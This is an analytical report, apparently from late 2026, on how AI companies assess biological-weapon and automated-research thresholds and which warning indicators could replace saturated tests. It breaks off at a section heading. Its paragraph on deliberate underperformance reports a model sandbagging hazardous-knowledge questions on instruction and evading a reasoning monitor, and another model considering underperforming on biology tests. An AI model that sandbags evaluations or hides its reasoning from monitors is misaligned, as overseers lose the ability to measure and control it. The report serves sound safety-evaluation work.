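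The model fell well short of that stricter standard. More than a dozen experts graded its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have taken a 4 from at least a third of them as a sign of the higher tier, but none gave a 4. The median was 2, and only two biology experts gave a 3. In a separate trial, ten biologists with access to the model each drafted a plan for a catastrophic agent, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

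The virology trial results, however, had begun to move towards the threshold. Average failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and another drop of that size would have brought them to 2.0. Anthropic does not list the trial among its tests of Mythos 5. It had counted the trial as evidence on novel weapons in February but classed it under known weapons in April, which is defensible because the protocol is already published. This ended a series of human-trial results that outsiders could have extrapolated, although automated scores, such as those for RNA design, continued.

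### Near the border

Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest piece of evidence for a threshold crossing came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant pathologists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists.

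Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If a working day is eight hours, the teams worked about 36 times faster.

Six teams are too few to show that the generalists were better. If specialist knowledge made no difference once everyone had the model, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. But that result would be unlikely if specialists had kept a large advantage, and the new threshold roughly describes a model that erases that advantage. Every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

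The evidence from weapons scenarios was less alarming. Five three-person teams produced plans with Mythos 5, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts said the model tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones and recovered poorly from its mistakes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not replace most kinds of world-class expertise but could probably speed up a well-resourced team and "materially increase their chances of success".

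That last finding is relevant to Mowshowitz's complaint, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about the May wording. He considered the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic was now considering only that one. A team that already has the specialist it needs could benefit greatly from Mythos 5 without that benefit counting towards the threshold.

Anthropic tightened its safeguards anyway. It restricted frontier biology research in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, and offered full capabilities only to vetted users. It also admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining the model without safeguards, for example by stealing it.

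The next two rulings were less dramatic. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for the public version of Mythos 5.1, and some biology reviewers were not convinced that the model was more capable than Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. For Mythos 5.2 Anthropic set two new scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and one involving rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 thought so in the second. Graders put the time saved at 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. (The 72.5 days for Mythos 5 came from a different task, so the figures do not form a trend.)

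Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agreed that the model was below the threshold. But he asked what higher number would have changed the ruling, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden increase in capability in advance. If the ruling rests mainly on the graders' feasibility score of 3 out of 10, Anthropic could say which score would reverse it.

As an early warning, the June statement still compares well with what happened in cybersecurity. Five months and two model releases later, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. If that is correct, the statement gave at least five months' notice, which the company used to put safeguards in place.

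### Whether gaps in the evidence favour "not crossed"

*Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, published by gentic.news, summarises an argument from LessWrong that companies judging whether a model has crossed a threshold tend to find that it has not. A company needs evidence covering nearly the whole route to a weapon to find that a model has crossed, but only one missing or uncertain step to find that it has not. Some step is always uncertain, because nobody can ethically test the whole route.

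A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that a weapon requires five abilities, each with its own test, and that a company clears any model that fails at least one test. If each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly showing a shortfall, a model with all five abilities passes every test only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the company wrongly clears it 41% of the time. With ten required abilities, that figure rises to 65%. If a model lacks one of the five abilities, and the test for that ability has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake, the company wrongly concludes that the model has crossed the threshold less than 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴).

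Some of Anthropic's tests could plausibly understate a model's ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites the RNA design task, in which people had two to three hours and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had also removed some hazardous material from Opus 4.6's training data, and noted that a sophisticated thief could plausibly restore the lost ability by training the model further.

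A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but it isn't evidence that Astra did so in the biology tests. Anthropic saw its helpful-only Mythos 5 consider refusing or underperforming on a small share of sensitive biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly change its conclusions.

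However, measurement gaps need not lead companies to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. At the first tier, the same sort of uncertainty led companies to treat models as having crossed by default, because they had to show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic used both approaches in the Mythos 5 card. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed the threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as having passed. It was also uncertain about novel weapons, but concluded that the model had not passed that threshold. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether a company requires evidence that a model is above the threshold or evidence that it is below, and the company can choose which.

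There are reasonable arguments for choosing differently at the higher tier. Restrictions aimed at expert misuse also affect experts doing useful work, and in February Anthropic was unsure whether society would benefit from blocking every relevant use. A default finding of "crossed" could mean blocking ordinary users from much of biology on every model that performs well. Mythos 5 had restrictions close to these without being designated as "crossed", so in this case the bias probably affected the label more than the protection. But Anthropic chose those restrictions itself, and a developer under more commercial pressure could cite the same ruling to justify doing nothing.

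Outsiders' agreement is only modestly reassuring. Greenblatt, Mowshowitz and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 each accepted the rulings they examined, but they worked mainly from evidence that Anthropic had published, so any error in that evidence would also affect their conclusions. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 note that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no outside check of its biology and chemistry findings. Anthropic had given outside groups access to a similar model to assess other risks.

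### Evidence that test scores overstate real help

Written tests can also overstate how much AI models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference is not statistically significant and is far smaller than the gaps written tests had suggested.

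The trial does not rule out a real benefit from AI help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which predate all the models in Anthropic's rulings from Opus 4.5 onwards.

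The trial is more useful as a caution about method than as evidence about experts. Novices lack practical laboratory skill, and advice on a screen may not supply it. A trained virologist has that skill, so they could make fuller use of better designs and faster reading in the laboratory. Anthropic similarly found that chemists with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. With Mythos Preview, though, several evaluators had reported that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned Anthropic that this could be an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

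The caution does apply to the time savings. Mythos 5 may have compressed 72.5 days of planning into 16 hours, but none of the teams had to make its plan work, and the experiments that follow may not go any faster. Anthropic noted that, for the virus in its own protocol trial, even a perfect score would leave a large gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult "even in expert hands". Anthropic's published human trials on the higher tier all end with a written plan, so they test experts' planning but not laboratory work, where the novices with AI help did no better than those without it.

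## Automated AI research: warnings for a threshold defined by its effects

Automated AI research happens inside the company that has to detect it. The developer can count the code its models write and measure the next model they help to build, whereas people grading a weapons plan have to guess what would happen if someone tried it in a laboratory. But because all three companies define their thresholds partly by the pace of progress, some of the evidence appears only after progress has begun to accelerate.

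### Why a change of pace gives late warning

A single strong model does not show that progress has sped up. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and needs three of them to tell a steeper trend from a lucky result. If its pace doubles, it will confirm the change six months later, after making what would have been a year's progress at the old pace.

The models also shorten the notice, because the better they get at research, the faster their successors approach the threshold. In the earlier example of an alert that gave five months' notice, models gained a steady half unit of ability a month and took eight months to climb to the threshold. If the pace instead rises evenly with ability, reaching one unit a month at the threshold, the climb takes:

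8 × ln 2 ≈ 5.5 months

Subtracting three months for testing and analysis leaves two and a half months. A developer that measured the pace when the alert went off would have expected twice as long.

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a warning in itself. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes the danger as automated research compounding and the effective scale of AI growing by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. In the report's worked example, scale grows ninefold in a normal year. Since 9 to the power 3.1 is roughly 1,000, the danger begins at about 3.1 times the normal pace, and a factor of 10¹⁰ corresponds to about 10.5 times. A doubling therefore gives warning only for as long as the pace takes to rise from 2 to 3.1 times normal, and nobody has data on how long that would be.

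Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models came from a new training method, and human researchers can produce that kind of acceleration on their own. A company applying a pace test has to separate its models' contribution from the effects of such advances and of extra computing power and staff.

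### From task tests to a staff survey

Until February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the company tested for it with research and engineering tasks.

Anthropic reported in its February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal task suite. On a second suite, which included scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' own projects, the model scored 0.613. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so the suite could no longer rule this out for Opus 4.6.

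On the third test, the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software engineering tasks, Opus 4.6 was still well below the maximum score, solving about 21 of 45. But a high score would not have shown that the model could do the job either. METR, a research organisation that evaluates how well AI models work on their own, found in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the benchmark's tests.

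The company therefore relied increasingly on surveying its staff. Claude Opus 4.5 counted as below the threshold if most respondents thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most estimated that it increased productivity less than threefold. This is a weak standard for ruling out a capability. A model could count as below the threshold even if a quarter of the people who worked with it every day thought it could do a junior colleague's job, a result that a cautious company would want to understand.

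For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff. It included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work). Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week and lacked the organisational knowledge needed to set priorities. They estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. Even if that median is right, doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress.

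Anthropic did not want to depend on these judgements alone, so when it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports served much of the purpose of the safety case that crossing the entry-level threshold would have required, so it mattered less whether Anthropic ruled that a model had crossed it.

This was a good response to an unreliable test, but it covered only part of the danger. The February Risk Report lists three concerns about automated research: AI models with dangerous goals, a sudden shift of power within or between countries, and an acceleration that makes many other AI risks arrive sooner. A sabotage report addresses only the first, because even a perfectly obedient model could cause the other two.

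### METR's objections to the survey

In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had seen the survey questions and some other unpublished material.

METR's most serious complaint about the survey was about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it impossible. It suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

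Five of the 16 had at first chosen something higher. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR objected that following up only on answers that implied high risk could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

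The survey's wording leaned the same way. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4", and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, which had run randomised trials on the subject, also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

The other major objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Showing that a model cannot replace a researcher does not rule out that case, which would count under the doubling test in Anthropic's policy.

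METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own test results and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. The lack of reports is sound evidence in a retrospective review, but it cannot give early warning because it depends on public use, which starts only after release and never happens for a model that a company uses only internally.

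Another weakness is that results from successive surveys are hard to compare. METR (2026) reports that in the next survey, 4 of 18 respondents (22%) thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its scaffolding. In the first survey, 31% had initially chosen something above the lowest answer for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, so either the follow-up conversations had corrected real misunderstandings in the first survey, or samples this small cannot detect even a large improvement. If the 22% is comparable with the 0% that Anthropic originally reported, opinion changed a lot in two months.

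Estimates of productivity rose too. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their productivity about fourfold, and the company reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the code figure alone implies that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but he thought the gain was probably too small to cause a large acceleration. The two positions are compatible because faster coding doesn't reduce the computing time that experiments need.

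### The August report and Model 2

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. It was also less sure of the rating, because its most concrete task tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

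The report also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data and did not plan to release. It was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but the gain was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, for how close such a model was to replacing its researchers. The model has to find the root cause of problems that came up inside the company and that staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It regards 85% as the score at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff. The last column gives the log-odds of each score, which make the steps between scores easier to compare.

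| Model | CoBench score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| Mark for full substitution | 85% | 1.73 |

A test with this much room is better than a saturated one, but it gives a poor forecast because the result depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview came out in April and the report covers events up to mid-July, so the step from Mythos Preview to Model 2 took about three months. Model 2 needs 3.7 more steps of that size, which would take about eleven months at the same pace. The step from Mythos 5, released in June, is larger and took six weeks at most, so the same calculation gives less than four months.

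Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview, even though the test dropped the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which should lower Mythos Preview's score more than any other model's. The test is either noisy or measures something that did not improve between the two models. It also starts from problems that somebody had already identified and solved, so a model could reach 85% and still be unable to decide what to investigate. The staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 had reported similar weaknesses, in ambiguous work and setting priorities.

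By contrast, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had introduced this version in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz estimated this lead at about a month of progress. He guessed that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the range of general skills that the index measures, because the model was meant for internal work. If he is right, a company's general index could rise at the usual rate while a specialised model pulled ahead in the one ability that matters for this threshold.

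The index showed one clear departure from the trend, when the Mythos models came in several months ahead of the line through their predecessors. Anthropic believed that AI's help with research had not caused the jump. In February, it had called this method of tracking progress "early-stage" and had low confidence in its estimate that the pace was steady. By August, it was relying on the method to show that the pace had not doubled.

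Anthropic also looked for acceleration outside AI. METR had criticised the February report for assuming, without an argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. The August report offered some support for this assumption. One person interviewed about robotics estimated a 10% speed-up, and experts in biotechnology saw little effect so far, because physical experiments still take as long as before.

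### What outsiders could see in the autumn

In a brief assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again rated the risk as low, described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", and found that the model's effect on research was in line with current trends. It added that METR's external testing was consistent with this.

METR then examined the pace of research at Anthropic directly, with a high level of access. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

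Trend evidence is more relevant to the threshold than task tests or surveys, but outsiders can check less of it. The best evidence that AI is accelerating research will often be a description of what the AI discovered, which is the information a competitor would most want. When Anthropic relied on task tests and a survey, METR could publish a detailed criticism without redactions.

METR published a graph of Anthropic's index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew it in several ways and found that the scores fit a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On an index where steady exponential progress makes a straight line, that slope would mean progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, which is less than double. METR had argued against a jump alone, and this reading adds a moderate acceleration to the jump.

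The result depends on how much of the improvement the jump accounts for, because a line through the same scores without a jump would be steeper. The graph contains few models, and dprkay had to guess which family some of the unnamed ones belong to. Whether Anthropic was moving at 1.6 times or twice its old pace could plausibly depend on one or two data points.

### What OpenAI's debugging score says about Critical

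OpenAI relies more on task tests. In one test from its current suite, the model has to debug 41 real research bugs. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, and OpenAI treated that as below its indicative threshold for High.

The score is some evidence that Astra was below High. But the test has only 41 problems, so chance could move the score by about 13 percentage points in either direction, and a later model can solve at most nine more. The test may show OpenAI that a model is nearing High and then stop being informative.

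The debugging test provides much less evidence about Critical. One way for a model to reach that level is to be a research agent better than the best human scientists. A model that fails on a fifth of real bugs probably isn't such an agent, if a superhuman researcher would have to be good at debugging. That assumption is somewhat doubtful, because in cybersecurity Astra reached Critical while still mediocre at evading detection. The other way is to cause a sustained fivefold speed-up, which no debugging test measures. OpenAI could reasonably infer that a model below High is too weak to cause such a speed-up, but that inference no longer holds once a model passes High.

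Outside evaluators had similar trouble with their tests. In the title of its November report on publicly available models, METR wrote that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming more difficult to measure.

### Google's steady index

Google DeepMind has published the clearest denial that its research has sped up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company had found no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One of Google's two thresholds requires the full automation of a team, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

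One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, so by its own account the score did not count towards the other threshold, which requires the use of AI to have caused the faster progress.

AI could have contributed even if the index held steady, because it could have been making up for improvements becoming harder to find. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in July, Google's index would still be a clear negative result.

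In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This remark and the October statement, made within two months of each other, may both be true, because AI that writes most of the code can help a company release models more often without making each year's total improvement larger. The remark also doesn't include a rate of progress, which the doubled-progress definition requires. The October statement is better evidence about the threshold because it rests on a measured trend, but the November remark is a reason to ask Google for the same index again.

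### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

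Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

The increase is more surprising than it looks, because standard scaling laws predict the opposite. In their simplest form,

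*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the effective scale of training, *E* is a floor that no model can get below, and *A* and *α* are constants. If *C* grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For the curve to become 7.1 times steeper, the logarithm of effective scale has to grow at least 7.1 times as fast.

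There are good reasons not to read that literally. Such a reading would put it far beyond Anthropic's doubling and well inside the range Anthropic considers dangerous. It would also exceed the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold, and it has lasted for several months.

The old rate of progress is a poor baseline. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it trained a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that any other has to beat.

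By a rough calculation, if 24 months of delayed progress and 6 months of normal progress arrive within the same six months, the measured pace is (24 + 6) / 6, or five times the underlying pace. The ratio would be higher still when compared with the stalled period before it, so a sevenfold break is possible without any contribution from AI. The catch-up would end once OpenAI had used up the delayed research and computing power, so a loss that kept falling at the same rate through 2027 would count against this explanation.

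Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress made before the break. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, so pretraining loss could largely fail to reflect the pace of progress that the company's Critical threshold describes. Measured by loss, progress before 2026 therefore looks slower than it was, which makes the acceleration since then look larger.

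Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

AI may still have caused some of the fall. Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Since he places that in the future, he may not think AI was the main cause in 2026. The sevenfold figure is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster than before, but only weak evidence that automated research was responsible. Knowing how much computing power went into each of the 13 models would show how much of the improvement came from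 bigger training runs and how much from better algorithms. To tell whether people or models had found the better algorithms, OpenAI would also need a record of where its research ideas came from.

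## Choosing new warning indicators

A good warning indicator gives people enough time to prepare, can be checked by someone other than the developer, and has weaknesses that are already known. The main candidates to replace the tests that are no longer useful are extra levels below a threshold, a limit on the length of task a model can complete, long trials on real targets, records of how staff use models, incident reports, and forecasts.

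### Levels below the threshold

Google DeepMind's two "tracked" levels are the only ones of this kind in the three companies' current policies. The weapons level covers models that help people with low to medium resources carry out attacks causing significant but not severe harm. The stealth level covers models that understand their situation and avoid basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. The levels are meant to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner", according to the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026).

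*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, distinguishes tracked levels, which mark dangers in their own right, from alert thresholds, which signal that a model may be approaching a critical level. The commentary criticizes Google for never explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Without that boundary, the weapons level may not give early warning, because it covers the same people as the critical level and a model could reach both at once. The stealth level is set below Google's AI research thresholds but measures a different ability. Google has no tracked level for cybersecurity, and it decides for itself when to involve outside experts.

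Anthropic writes in its July 2026 policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but it does not define any such thresholds.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, the June 2026 LessWrong post that argued that gaps in evidence favour "not crossed", makes a fuller proposal for biology. It recommends keeping the existing thresholds for known and novel weapons and adding warning levels between them, each tied to one bottleneck in developing a weapon. The triggers would use data that companies can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task with a model's help or how much they have to correct the model. If a trigger went off, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so.

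Anthropic's virology trial shows how such a warning level might have worked. Critical failures per plan fell from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview would have crossed a warning level of 4.5 failures in April 2026, two months before Anthropic described Mythos 5 as near its higher threshold. However, the measure is noisy, since Opus 4.5 had done better than Opus 4.6, and it is easy to pick the right warning level in hindsight.

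Time saved would have been a worse trigger. Graders estimated that Mythos 5 saved 72.5 working days on one task and that Mythos 5.2 saved 15 on another. The older model would have crossed a 30-day threshold, but its successor would not have.

A trigger based on time saved needs a fixed task, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such a task. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If a later model brought another 1.8-fold speed-up over Fable 5, the total speed-up over Opus 4.6 would be about 3.2-fold. Outsiders can repeat this test with any public model. However, the task stops being useful once nobody can make the script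 much faster, and a gain in optimising code may not carry over to deciding which experiments to run.

### A limit on task length

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a single trigger based on general ability. Development would halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months. An independent body would judge whether that had happened. The author chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts, but concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

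The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task in a large set, runs the model six times on each, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

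The date on which the trigger would go off depends on the current horizon *H*, the limit *L* and the doubling time *d*:

months until the limit = *d* × log₂(*L* / *H*)

Two months of 40-hour weeks is about 347 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, is a reasonable starting point. Getting from 12 hours to 347 takes 4.85 doublings.

| Doubling time | Months after February 2026 | Trigger goes off |
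|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (assumed in the proposal) | 17 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | 19 | September 2027 |
| 7 months (the 2019 to 2025 trend) | 34 | December 2028 |

The starting figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. With a four-month doubling time, that interval alone puts the trigger date anywhere from late November 2026 to February 2028. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, shifting the trigger date by nearly five months.

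METR also cannot yet measure horizons near this limit. In May 2026, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The proposed limit is more than 20 times as long. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on two-month tasks would mean paying experts for two months per attempt, and some attempts would fail.

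In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The date when a warning is triggered could therefore depend heavily on how many judgement tasks the set contains.

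Extrapolating the horizon assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Models therefore got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is a similar range between 16 hours and two months where difficulty hardly rises. If there is, models could reach the trigger much sooner than the table suggests.

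A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the same pattern holds for longer tasks, a model will reliably complete some two-month projects before its horizon reaches two months, and those projects could include dangerous ones.

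### Trials on real targets

In its Astra trials, OpenAI gave the model a general goal and real, well-defended software, with no help from OpenAI's experts. This kind of trial measures the dangerous ability directly, so it should rarely raise a false alarm. Outside testers can repeat it if they have access to the model, and software makers can confirm any flaws the model finds. The drawback is that a model that completes an attack already has the ability the warning was meant to predict.

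Recording how far each attempt gets could give earlier warning. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model has the same independent 80% chance of succeeding at each one, it completes about 1% of its attacks. That rises to 12% with a 90% chance per step, 36% with 95%, and 67% with 98%. Measuring the steps separately would let a developer follow the improvement from much weaker models, whereas counting only complete attacks would show almost nothing until the model was good at every step, and then a rapid rise.

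The steps of a real attack depend on one another, and one especially hard step can block the whole attack. When a new model solves that step, success may jump without much change in the average across steps.

### Records of real work

Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The same logs could show which tasks staff give to models and how often staff have to step in.

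Such records can correct a misleading benchmark. Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap also held at a 50% success rate, and both horizons doubled every four months, a warning set at a two-month horizon would trigger about 20 months later for OpenAI's real work than for benchmark tasks. The delay could be longer, since Naam found OpenAI's internal figure growing much more slowly than the extrapolations.

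*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI. Hong tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general capability index. A warning based on that index alone could easily come too early.

Outsiders depend on the company for most of this evidence. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR made its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later.

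### Incidents as indicators

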